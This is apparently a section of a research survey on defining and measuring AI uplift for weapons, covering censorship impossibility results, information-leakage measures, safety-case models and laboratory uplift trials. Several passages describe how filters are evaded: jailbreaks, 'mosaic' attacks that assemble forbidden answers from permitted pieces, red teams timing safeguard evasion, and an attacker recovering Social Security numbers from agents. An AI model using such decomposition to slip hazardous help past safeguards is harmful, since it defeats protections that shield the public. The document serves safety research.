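*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter using a set P of permitted texts. The filter passes on any model output in P and replaces any other output with a permitted text such as "I am unable to answer". It checks each output by itself, like the single-trajectory rules described earlier.

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that judges meaning therefore cannot separate harmful programs from harmless ones in every case. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

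Private codes, such as adding a fixed number to the first digit, cause a different problem, which Glukhov and colleagues state in general terms. If a model can disguise its output in any reversible way, and the filter has no information about which disguises the user can undo, any permitted text might be a forbidden text in disguise. A consistent filter must then permit everything or nothing.

A filter could look for exact words instead of meanings, but an actor can still combine permitted outputs, a method the paper calls "Mosaic Prompts". In the extreme case, where the assistant may say only "yes" or "no", seven truthful replies can identify a two-digit code, because they have 128 possible combinations and there are only 100 codes. In this worst case, only a filter that permits a single output is safe.

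The paper also explains why combining outputs doesn't always help an actor. Every text is made of letters, and a useful model has to be able to output letters, but someone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. Pieces are dangerous only if they add to what the actor knows, and a set of permitted texts doesn't account for the actor's knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat censorship as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring. The conference version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), calls for new definitions of censorship and suggests information flow control as a model.

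### Wanting an output and wanting an answer

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, provide such a definition by distinguishing two kinds of adversary.

A *security adversary* wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each question q has a set of forbidden replies, and the adversary scores 1 for getting one of them and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if no reply to any question scores 1. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks work gradually over several messages, but the goal is still a forbidden text, which a filter might catch.

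An *inferential adversary* wants the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care which texts reveal it. One example is the actor who asks for the vault's code one digit at a time. The adversary's success depends on how much its belief in the right answer rises, so it can succeed without receiving any forbidden reply.

Glukhov and colleagues found that permitted answers, when combined, improved a weaker model's answers on a proxy test of hazardous knowledge.

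Glukhov and colleagues want AI developers to move from forbidding particular texts to limiting what people can infer from them, and they compare this to a change in data privacy. Organisations once tried to protect people by deleting names from datasets, but others could still identify individuals from unusual combinations of the remaining details. Differential privacy instead limits how much any release can depend on one person's data, so nobody has to decide which details are sensitive.

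### Impermissible information leakage

Let p₀ be the actor's belief in the correct hazardous answer before the conversation, and p₁ the belief afterwards. Impermissible information leakage is

IIL = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The factor p₁ accounts for how confident the actor becomes, since the logarithm alone depends only on the ratio by which belief grows. If one actor's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.009, both grow ninefold, so the logarithm is the same. But the first actor is now nearly certain, while the second still has almost no idea. Multiplying by p₁ makes the leakage a hundred times larger in the first case.

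| Case | Belief before | Belief after | ln(p₁/p₀) | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain at the end | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Still almost ignorant | 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| The assistant gives the first digit | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| The assistant gives the whole code | 0.01 | 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| The assistant repeats the library book | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| A one-in-a-million belief becomes certain | 0.000001 | 1 | 13.82 | 13.82 |

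The measure gives sensible results for the vault example. Revealing the whole code scores twenty times as high as revealing the first digit, and repeating the library book's contents scores zero if p₀ already includes what the actor could have read there.

However, similar rises in belief can produce very different amounts of leakage, so leakage is not the same as uplift. In the fourth and last rows, belief rises by almost the same amount, from nearly nothing to certainty, yet the leakage is three times as large in the last row. In Alvim and colleagues' comparison, the leakage is 0.39 nats for a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and 3.78 nats for an equal rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001.

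### Why only hazardous answers count

A model may reply differently each time, so Glukhov and colleagues also define an expected leakage. If h is a possible record of the conversation and A is the set of hazardous answers to the actor's question, it is

Σ_h P(h) Σ_{a in A} p(a|h) ln( p(a|h) / p(a) )

To get the expected leakage, we add up the leakage for every hazardous answer and average the total over possible conversations. The assistant that reveals the whole code one time in ten, and otherwise says nothing, has an expected leakage of 0.1 × 4.61, or 0.46 nats.

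If the inner sum included every answer, this would be the formula for Shannon leakage. Glukhov and colleagues leave out the harmless answers because a developer has no reason to stop an actor from becoming confident in one of them. Suppose the code is 47 but a reply convinces the actor that it is 12. Shannon leakage would be high because the actor has gone from complete uncertainty to certainty, but a sum that counts only 47 gives a leakage of zero, which is correct because the actor will now use the wrong code.

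An assistant can comply with a leakage limit by lying, so a developer that wants an honest model would need a separate rule against lying.

### A limit for k questions

A (k, ε)-information-censorship mechanism keeps expected leakage at or below ε when an actor asks k questions. This limit must hold for every set of k questions and every prior in a specified set Φ, which represents what different actors might believe at the start. The requirement therefore bounds leakage in the worst case over actors and questions, but only on average over replies.

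Checking every possible set of k questions is a huge task. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start with a mechanism that limits the leakage from any single question to ε, and give a bound for k questions:

leakage from k questions ≤ kε + D

D measures how much the replies depend on one another once the answer to the hazardous question is fixed. The mechanism has no memory of earlier questions, because an actor can always start a new conversation.

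When the code is split into three shares, each share alone leaks nothing, so ε and kε are both zero, and the entire leak from the three shares together appears in D. A developer therefore can't ignore D just because each reply looks safe on its own.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that D is zero if the hazardous answer completely determines each reply. They conclude that k questions then leak at most kε, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose the code is 47 and a truthful assistant answers only two questions, whether the code is 47 or lower and whether it is 47 or higher. Both answers are yes. The first alone leaves 48 possible codes and leaks 0.015 nats, while the second alone leaves 53 and leaks 0.012. The bound for both is therefore 0.03 nats, but together they leave only one possible code and leak 4.6 nats.

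The bound also fails when the leakage is averaged over all the codes the actor considers possible, as in the proof, instead of being calculated for the true one. Each question then leaks at most 0.007 nats, which gives a bound of 0.015, but the two together leak 0.046. The proof's last step is wrong because it sums probabilities over all answers, while the measure includes only hazardous ones.

If every answer counts, the averaged version of the bound holds, but the measure becomes Shannon leakage, which includes harmless conclusions. Kaneko and Baldwin use Shannon leakage, so their rule for adding up replies holds. They also apply it to other targets, including how far an attacker can restore information that a developer tried to delete from a model.

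The (k, ε) requirement is still a coherent rule, but a developer who wants to count only hazardous answers can't test it by checking questions one at a time and has to measure sets of questions together.

### Answering at random

To show that a mechanism can meet the limit for a single question, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, the coin-flipping survey method described earlier. With probability t the mechanism returns the model's reply. Otherwise it returns a safe text, such as an empty one. If L is the largest expected leakage that any single question could cause without the mechanism, then

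t = ε / L, or 1 if L is already within the limit

Suppose L is 2 nats and the limit is 0.1. Then t is 0.05, so the user gets the real reply 5% of the time. If the limit has to cover ten questions, each question may leak only 0.01, so t falls to 0.005 and the user gets one real reply in two hundred. Both values of t assume that D is zero and that the bound holds, which it may not.

For the vault, L is 4.6 nats, so with a limit of 0.1 for a single question the mechanism returns the real reply, which contains the whole code, about 2.2% of the time. An actor who asks ten times has a 20% chance of getting the code, or 2.2% if the developer has spread the limit over the ten questions. A developer might find even a 2.2% chance unacceptable for a secret that could cause a catastrophe, and a limit on average leakage doesn't account for that objection.

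*The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* raises a related concern about privacy guarantees that average over possible datasets instead of possible replies. It argues that nobody can take back a private fact once it is out, so a guarantee that fails in an unusual case may fail exactly when it matters. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous answer, which nobody can take back once a model has given it.

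### Safe replies and worst cases

The guarantee also assumes that the safe text leaks nothing. This is plausible for an empty reply if a random draw determines when to send it, but not if the model's own refusals depend on the code.

Harmless-looking replies may not be safe either. Fairoze and colleagues trained an attacker that exploited the leakage in such replies to recover complete US Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The numbers were in the agents' context, so this doesn't show that the attack would work on scientific knowledge a model learned in training.

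L is also hard to find because it is a maximum over every possible question. If testers find a worst case of 2 nats but some untested question leaks 4, the mechanism returns real replies twice as often as it should, and leakage can reach 0.2 instead of 0.1.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) analyses a simpler version of the problem, in which each reply either leaks or doesn't. A single leaking reply proves that a leak is possible, but the probability of a leak may still be within the permitted limit, so a developer could publish a valid certificate for a model already known to leak. To certify the limit, an auditor has to show that the probability stays within it for every prompt. Tests on only some of the prompts can't establish this, so a model could pass all of them and still fail to qualify.

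### What honest users lose

Glukhov and colleagues prove two results about how much value honest users lose. If safe texts are worth nothing to a user, the mechanism reduces the expected value of a reply to exactly t times its value without the mechanism. In the example with L = 2 and a limit of 0.1, an honest user then loses 95% of the value.

Their other result covers every mechanism that meets the limit for single questions, not just randomised response. It considers an honest user who also wants information, and shows that

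what the user learns ≤ ε + R + B

R is the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if the answer to the hazardous question were known. B is how much the actor learns about harmless answers from the reply. The bound holds for every hazardous question and every prior in Φ, so the question and prior that give the smallest total limit how much the user can learn.

Suppose all hundred codes count as hazardous answers, which makes B zero, and a customer wants to know only the first digit. Anyone who knows the code knows its first digit, so R is zero too. With ε at 0.1, the customer can learn at most 0.1 nats on average, while a full answer would provide 2.3. If the customer instead asks when the bank opens, knowing the code doesn't help, so R is the customer's whole uncertainty about the opening time and the bound allows a complete answer.

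Randomised response would withhold the opening time as often as the code if it were applied to every question. Much of the loss of useful answers therefore comes from the mechanism and not from the limit. A developer could apply randomised response only to risky questions, but would then need a way to recognise them, which filters have trouble doing when an actor asks only for harmless-looking pieces. When the answer to a question overlaps heavily with a hazardous one, as the chemistry student's does, no mechanism can avoid this loss.

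*SNEAK* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in a game where a model must send a message that identifies a secret to an ally without revealing it to an opponent. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the opponent more. But people informed the ally about as well while leaking much less, so the models leaked more than they needed to. The result is only partly encouraging for weapons uplift, because the game depends on the ally and the opponent having different information. An honest student and an attacker may know the same things and ask the same question, and then any answer that helps one also helps the other.

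### What a developer has to supply

The framework needs a collection of priors, a list of hazardous questions, and a set of hazardous answers to each question. These are as hard to supply as the priors and gain functions discussed earlier.

How often the mechanism can answer may depend heavily on the choice of priors. A complete answer leaks ln(1/p₀), which grows without bound as p₀ shrinks. For an actor with an initial belief of one in a million, a limit of 0.1 nats allows a real reply only 0.7% of the time. If Φ includes actors whose initial beliefs are arbitrarily close to zero, the mechanism must never answer. A developer therefore can't include every possible actor as a precaution and has to decide which ones are realistic.

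In an estimate of uplift, p₀ must reflect the baseline as well as what the actor believed before the conversation. Otherwise an assistant that repeats the digit in the library book would be counted as leaking 0.23 nats to an actor who hasn't read it.

Measuring leakage can require comparing two people's beliefs, one with the assistant and one without. According to *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025), such a comparison after a single observation is meaningful only if we know that one person's knowledge includes the other's. Someone who spent a week with the assistant and someone who spent it in the library may each know things the other doesn't, and a single number for leakage would not show that difference.

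Even with a perfect baseline, the framework measures only an actor's beliefs, and an actor who is sure of the right answer may still be unable to use it.

Two lines of work from 2026 try to avoid withholding answers from everybody. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for cyber misuse across many conversations together. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, it refused at least one request in 85% of attack campaigns and in 4.3% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that looked at each conversation separately had to refuse something in 9% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. The cross-conversation monitor places a small burden on honest users compared with randomised response, but it offers no guarantee about the campaigns it misses, and the paper says the method doesn't solve the problem.

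*Magnet* (2026) also tracks users across sessions, but argues that defenders should separate a user's intent from the capability the user has built up, and monitor what the user has progressively enabled the system to produce. Such a monitor would not distinguish a student from an attacker who had obtained the same things. It could still detect a program or a finished design that gives its owner a new ability, even if no one's beliefs about the answer to a hazardous question had changed.

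## The case for measuring what an actor can accomplish

The harm in weapons uplift is a rise in an actor's chance of success. Knowledge can cause that rise, but so can money, materials, equipment or another person's skilled work. A prohibition could therefore limit the rise, whatever its cause, and count leaked information only to the extent that it changes what the actor can accomplish.

To state this exactly, let S₁ be the set of plans an actor could carry out with the AI system, and S₀ the set the same actor could carry out without it. Each plan has some probability of success, given the actor's time, money and skill. Uplift is then

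U = max over S₁ of P(success) − max over S₀ of P(success)

This measure is the actor's best chance of success with the system minus their best chance without it. The plans must rely only on what the actor can find out. Otherwise "dial the right code" would count as a plan even if the actor had no way to learn the code, as it does in some strategy logics. The contents of S₀ depend on the choice of baseline.

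An actor can always ignore the system, so S₁ contains every plan in S₀ and U is never negative. But real people don't always find the best plan. Someone may follow bad advice and do worse than they would have alone, so the difference measured in an experiment can be negative even when U is large.

### A vault that opens and a door that sticks

Suppose an agent controls the vault door. The actor asks it to open the vault, and the agent does so and reports "done", whatever the code is. The actor's chance of getting the contents rises from 0.01 to 1.

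The report is the same for every code, so it satisfies noninterference, including the probabilistic version. The agent's channel matrix has a single column with a 1 in every row. Shannon leakage, min-entropy leakage, impermissible information leakage and capacity are all zero, because the reply can't improve anybody's choices. But the agent has changed the world so that the actor no longer needs to choose a code.

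One reply is to pick a different secret. If the vault holds letters, we can protect their text instead of the code, and opening the door then leaks a lot of information. But if the vault holds gold, the actor wants the gold and not a description of it, and the same is true of weapons.

Now suppose the agent can't touch the door, and the door is so heavy that the actor can work it only 5% of the time, even with the right code. Without help, the chance of success is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The assistant then tells the actor the code. Leakage is complete, at 6.64 bits of entropy or 4.61 nats of impermissible leakage, the same as with an ordinary door. But the actor's chance of success rises to only 0.05.

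A gain function can account for the heavy door. If dialling the right code is worth 0.05 instead of 1, additive leakage is 0.05 − 0.0005 = 0.0495, which equals the uplift. Measures that consider only the actor's beliefs go wrong in this case. No gain function can handle the first case, because the analyst fixes the available actions and their values before the assistant replies, and the agent contributes only by changing them, so that "walk in" always works after it has acted.

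### Ratios and differences again

The heavy door also makes the choice between a ratio and a difference matter more.

| Help | Chance without it | Chance with it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the code, ordinary door | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Tells the code, heavy door | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.0495 |
| Works the heavy door, but the actor must guess the code | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.0095 |
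| Opens the heavy door without the actor | 0.0005 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.9995 |

Telling the code makes success a hundred times more likely with either door, which sounds alarming. With the heavy door it adds less than five percentage points, which sounds tolerable. Both descriptions are correct. Success needs the right code and a working door, so its probability is a product:

P = p(code) × p(door)

If the assistant raises the first factor from p to p′, it multiplies P by p′/p, however often the door works. The increase in P is (p′ − p) × p(door), which is small when the door seldom works. Unlike the ratio, the difference therefore depends on every stage, not only the one the assistant improved.

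Evaluators use both ratios and differences. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic's trials used a ratio. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as those without it, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Gupta and colleagues used a difference, counting an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points for a probability. If we applied both thresholds to the chance of success, telling an actor the code at the heavy door would far exceed the ratio threshold but fall short of the difference threshold.

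For weapons, the difference is still the better measure because it tracks expected deaths, but the limit has to be small enough for the stakes. If ten actors a year make an attempt, raising each one's chance of success by nine percentage points adds almost one successful attack a year on average.

### The uplift model in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant whose safeguards are supposed to keep novices from causing large-scale harm. The central part of the case is a model of uplift that converts chances of success into expected damage.

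The model starts from the time an actor invests. Let p(t) be the probability that an attempt succeeds if the actor spends time t on it, and let f(t) describe how much time different actors are willing to spend. If there are a attempts a year and each success causes damage D, the annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over all actors. Calculating R with the curve for a world with the assistant, and again with the curve for a world without it, gives two risks, and uplift is the first minus the second. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the wrong curve, evidently by mistake.)

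Safeguards enter as lost time. A red team, whose members earn money by getting past the safeguards, shows how long it takes to get answers to r harmful requests. If that takes E(r), and an actor facing no safeguards would make Q requests per unit of time, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the success curve for the assistant without safeguards and p_post is the curve with them. With safeguards, an actor takes longer to reach the same chance of success, and some actors will have given up by then.

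In a small example, a vault has an ordinary door and no alarm, and each try at the code takes a minute. Half of the actors give up after four minutes and half after eight. Without safeguards, the assistant gives the first digit immediately, which leaves ten codes. With safeguards, an actor needs five minutes to find a jailbreak, which then works every time.

| Time the actor will spend | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
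|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 8 minutes | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

In the table, the safeguards reduce uplift from 0.54 to 0.09, but the second figure should be 0.11 because the table's zero is too low. An actor with only four minutes could ignore the assistant and start dialling, which gives a 0.04 chance of success and raises the average with safeguards to 0.17. Without this correction, a safeguard that nobody could evade would produce negative uplift, wrongly implying that the assistant's existence stops people from trying codes by themselves.

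The error comes from one of the model's six assumptions, that actors make the same requests in the same order however long evasion takes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them conservative. Here a developer could do so by using the higher of the curves with and without the assistant for each amount of time.

The model's great advantage is that its calculation is the same whatever makes p(t) rise, whether the assistant explained something, ordered something or did the work. It also separates a failure of the safeguards from the harm that follows. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues let a jailbreak suddenly defeat all the safeguards. Forbidden answers became available immediately, but the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attempts take time. The three months depend on parameters chosen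 for illustration, and a harm that takes only a few days to cause would have no such delay.

Another assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, but more people may try if an assistant makes an attempt look easy. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by writing expected harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance of success and h the harm per success, and AI can change any of the three. Suppose ten people a year attempt something with a 5% chance of success, and an assistant encourages twenty more to try without improving anyone's chance. The expected number of successes triples from 0.5 to 1.5, but uplift for each actor is zero, so a rule about each actor's chance of success would not capture the increase.

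### Knowing without being able

Historians of weapons programmes have described many obstacles that arise from a lack of tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* defines, quoting the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". It includes the skill of a good technician and an experienced designer's sense of which small changes matter.

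In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, even if every document survived.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet plant that received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had designed a biological weapon. Its staff couldn't produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years. Some of the missing knowledge belonged to individuals, some to teams and some to the way an organisation worked. She concludes that written instructions from an AI system are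 a poor proxy for capability, partly because people without the relevant skills can't tell when the instructions are wrong.

This history shows that an actor with complete information can still have a low chance of success, but not that the chance stays low if the actor persists. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a nuclear programme, but will probably make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He gives the example of the Livermore laboratory in California, founded in 1952, whose designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos and still failed in their first two tests. They were also trying new designs and materials, so the failures may not be due to missing tacit knowledge alone. In the terms of the safety case, Dennis is claiming that missing skill moves the success curve to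 the right, which deters an actor with a few weeks to spare much more than a government with ten years.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) altogether reject the reassurance drawn from tacit knowledge, arguing that safety assessments rely on it and may create a false sense of security. They use cases such as a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive to identify elements of success that language models can put into words. Their disagreement with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is largely about the words "perhaps cannot be" in the definition of tacit knowledge. If a patient adviser can put most of the skill into words, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than it seems.

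### Being able without knowing

Tacit knowledge is a barrier for actors who have to do the work themselves, but those who can have the work done for them need much less of it. Dennis gives the example, from long before AI agents, of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the technique into machines, and now a laboratory can start using the method by buying a machine and training its staff to use it, without acquiring the skill the method once required.

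An AI agent can provide the same kind of help in three general ways.

An agent can buy goods for a customer, who may never learn where they came from or why the agent chose them. The customer then has the goods but would do no better on a test of their knowledge.

Many processes fail because nobody notices that a batch has gone wrong. An agent connected to an instrument can measure the result, correct the next step and tell its user only that the batch is ready. The agent uses the information in the reading, so the user doesn't need it.

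An AI model can also do skilled work, or direct a machine that does. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of AI agents' biology skills that major AI companies use, included a trial in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a protocol for joining pieces of DNA and ran it successfully on a liquid-handling robot. This is a common laboratory procedure and far from building a weapon, but someone who asked for the result could have received it without learning the protocol or how to handle a pipette.

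According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the software scaffolding that lets a model plan and use tools can make the system more capable than the model alone, and can enable help that the model would otherwise restrict. A developer that tested only the model's answers could therefore underestimate what a customer can accomplish with the finished product.

### The stage that limits success

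The two factors of the heavy door extend to any number of stages. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first stage, p₂ the chance of completing the second given that the first succeeded, and so on, then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

This is exact, because each probability is conditional on the earlier successes. Anterola and colleagues apply it to biological weapons, where some stages mainly require information and others depend on materials, equipment and skill. Even very large help with the informational stages may do little to raise the overall probability of success if the other stages remain difficult.

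Suppose a project has four stages. The actor completes the planning stage with probability 0.2 and each of the others with probability 0.1, so the probability P of completing the whole project is 0.0002. An assistant that makes the planning perfect raises P to 0.001. Perfect advice on a single stage cannot raise P above the product of the other stages' probabilities. An agent that raises all four stages only to 0.5 raises P to 0.0625, over sixty times as high as with the assistant.

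This reassurance is limited because a stage may offer several routes, and the actor needs only one to work. If the vault had three doors and the actor could try them all, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of getting through at least one would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A model that included only one door would put the chance at 5%, which is far too low.

The difficult stages may also become easier. Anterola and colleagues point to laboratory automation and to AI tools that design biological molecules, which can turn a physical problem into an informational one. They therefore treat the protection the hardest stages provide as "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". They also find that evaluations measure the informational stages most, which now limit success least. No test they examined covers every stage while also being widely accepted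 and still hard enough to tell strong models apart.

### What trials have measured

The direct way to estimate uplift is to give some people the system, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do a task. For weapons, researchers can't let anyone finish the task, so they have to measure something close to it.

Most trials have measured plans. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts and divided them into three groups. One group planned without the model, one planned with it from the start, and one planned without it and then revised the plan with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. In two of the four weapon domains, the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in almost the same share of cases, 69% and 68%, yet only the domain with 68% showed material uplift. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades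 are only experts' forecasts of what would have happened.

The AI company Reflection had participants write plans with either its own model or Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the study was small, that its results were not statistically significant, and that it did not cover tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or access to materials. Such a study can help show whether a new model adds to what existing models provide, but not what either adds compared with having no model.

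In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how novices performed in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model a demanding virology workflow. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. The researchers randomly gave them access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

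Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

Other results leaned towards a benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This analysis makes better use of the data, but it deserves less weight than a test chosen in advance,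 and its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The participants' behaviour also fits the literature on tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or careful handling look like. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

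### What the null result leaves open

Hong and colleagues' trial is valuable evidence that high scores on written tests don't translate directly into laboratory success, but much weaker evidence that AI gives novices no uplift.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it found. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A rise of that size would matter a great deal when the potential harm is catastrophic.

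The trial also measured what people did, not the best they could have done. The AI group had the internet too, so they could have followed any plan open to the other group. Their lower completion rate therefore can't mean that their best chance of success was lower. It may reflect luck, bad advice or poor use of the models. Four in ten of them never uploaded an image to a model. A more practised group might have gained more, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

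The trial also tested old models, since most of the participants' sessions took place before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Participants used AI as an adviser and did the physical work themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how much an agent that could do some of that work would help. They also chose their materials from an inventory in an equipped laboratory, so the trial couldn't measure help with buying supplies or setting up a laboratory.

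The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. It cites a recent study in which models without safeguards gave substantially more help than the internet alone on tasks standing in for the steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but the report cautions that they were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and went out of date quickly. A developer can't assume that a null result holds for a new model without running another trial. Reflection is still at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

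### What should the formula observe?

Experiments that measure success rates can be used alongside formal rules. A limit on the difference between two success rates is itself a hyperproperty, because it compares runs with the assistant to runs without it. The HyperPCTL formula given earlier for the vault is one such limit.

The formal view failed in the case of the agent that reports "done" only because we applied it to the wrong events. We varied the code and observed the report, which didn't change. If we instead vary whether the assistant is present and observe the door, the change is as large as it can be. Noninterference doesn't specify what to vary or what to observe, so those who want to limit leakage and those who want to limit success disagree about which events to observe.

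A developer can record a model's replies on its own computers and estimate how much they reveal, without recruiting anyone. If the assistant can only send messages, a limit on capacity also limits how much a reply can multiply any actor's chance of success. This bound no longer applies once the assistant can act, as the open vault example shows.

Observing whether the actor succeeds avoids this gap but requires a model of the actor and of everything the actor has to do after the conversation ends. Nobody can safely test the final event, so a developer has to observe something earlier, such as a graded plan, a completed laboratory task or a delivery, and each of these leaves out the later stages. For an AI agent, the record should include at least what it has bought, measured and made, as well as what it has told its user.

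## Which executions should be compared?

In computer security, it is usually easy to decide what to vary. A vault code is an input to the system and could have been different, so a tester can run the same assistant once with 47 and once with 12. A hazardous scientific fact is the same in every run that has ever taken place, which leaves nothing to compare with the run in which the assistant explains it. Someone has to construct the alternative, and there are at least four ways to do so:

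- Change the secret. The same assistant runs in a world where the code, or the fact, is different, and we compare its replies.
- Remove the assistant. The same actor tries without it, and we compare the chances of success.
- Change the training data. A second model learns from the same data without the hazardous material, and we compare the two models' replies.
- Compare beliefs. We look at what the actor believes before and after the conversation, as Glukhov and colleagues do.

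### How the comparisons judge the vault

Suppose the assistant learned the code from a memo in its training data, so that all four comparisons apply. The table shows whether there is any difference under each one. A rule would still need to set the largest acceptable difference.

| Help | Change the code | Remove the assistant | Leave out the memo | Compare beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
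| Tells the first digit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opens the vault | No | Yes | No | No |
| Repeats the library book | If the book changes with the code | No | If the training data also lack the book | If the actor hasn't read it |

The most important disagreement between the two comparisons is over the agent that opens the vault. Comparing runs with and without the agent reveals its help, as in the earlier example of the agent that reported "done". Comparing runs with different codes doesn't, because the agent is present in both, so the comparison doesn't measure its contribution.

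Observing the door instead of the replies doesn't fix the problem, because an assistant that tells everyone the code would also pass. The actor hears "47" and gets in when the code is 47, and hears "12" and gets in when it is 12, so whether the door opens no longer depends on the code. An actor who always dials 42 without help would fail the same test, because the door opens only when the code is 42. So we should observe the replies if we vary the secret, and observe success if we vary the assistant's presence.

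Comparing runs with and without the memo also fails to detect that the vault was opened, provided the agent can work the door without knowing the code. If the agent had to dial the code itself, only the model that had seen the memo could reliably open the door, and an observer watching the door would notice the difference. Comparing the actor's beliefs fails to detect the help in both cases, because the actor learns nothing about the code.

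Only removing the assistant gives a clear verdict on the library book, because the baseline already includes every source the actor could use. That baseline ignores the real help given to an actor who could have gone to the library but never would have. If we instead change the code but leave the book as printed, the assistant repeats the same digit in both runs and passes. If the book changes with the code, as an accurate book would, the reply changes too and the assistant fails. Leaving out the memo doesn't affect what the model outputs about the book, unless the developer also left out the book because it mentions the code. Comparing beliefs, as before, counts the digit as help to an actor who hasn't read the book.

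When the secret is a scientific fact, it is hard even to describe what changing it would mean. If one chemical reaction went differently, much else in chemistry would have to change, and it isn't clear what should stay the same. We could instead vary the fact among the possibilities the actor can't rule out, but that amounts to comparing beliefs.

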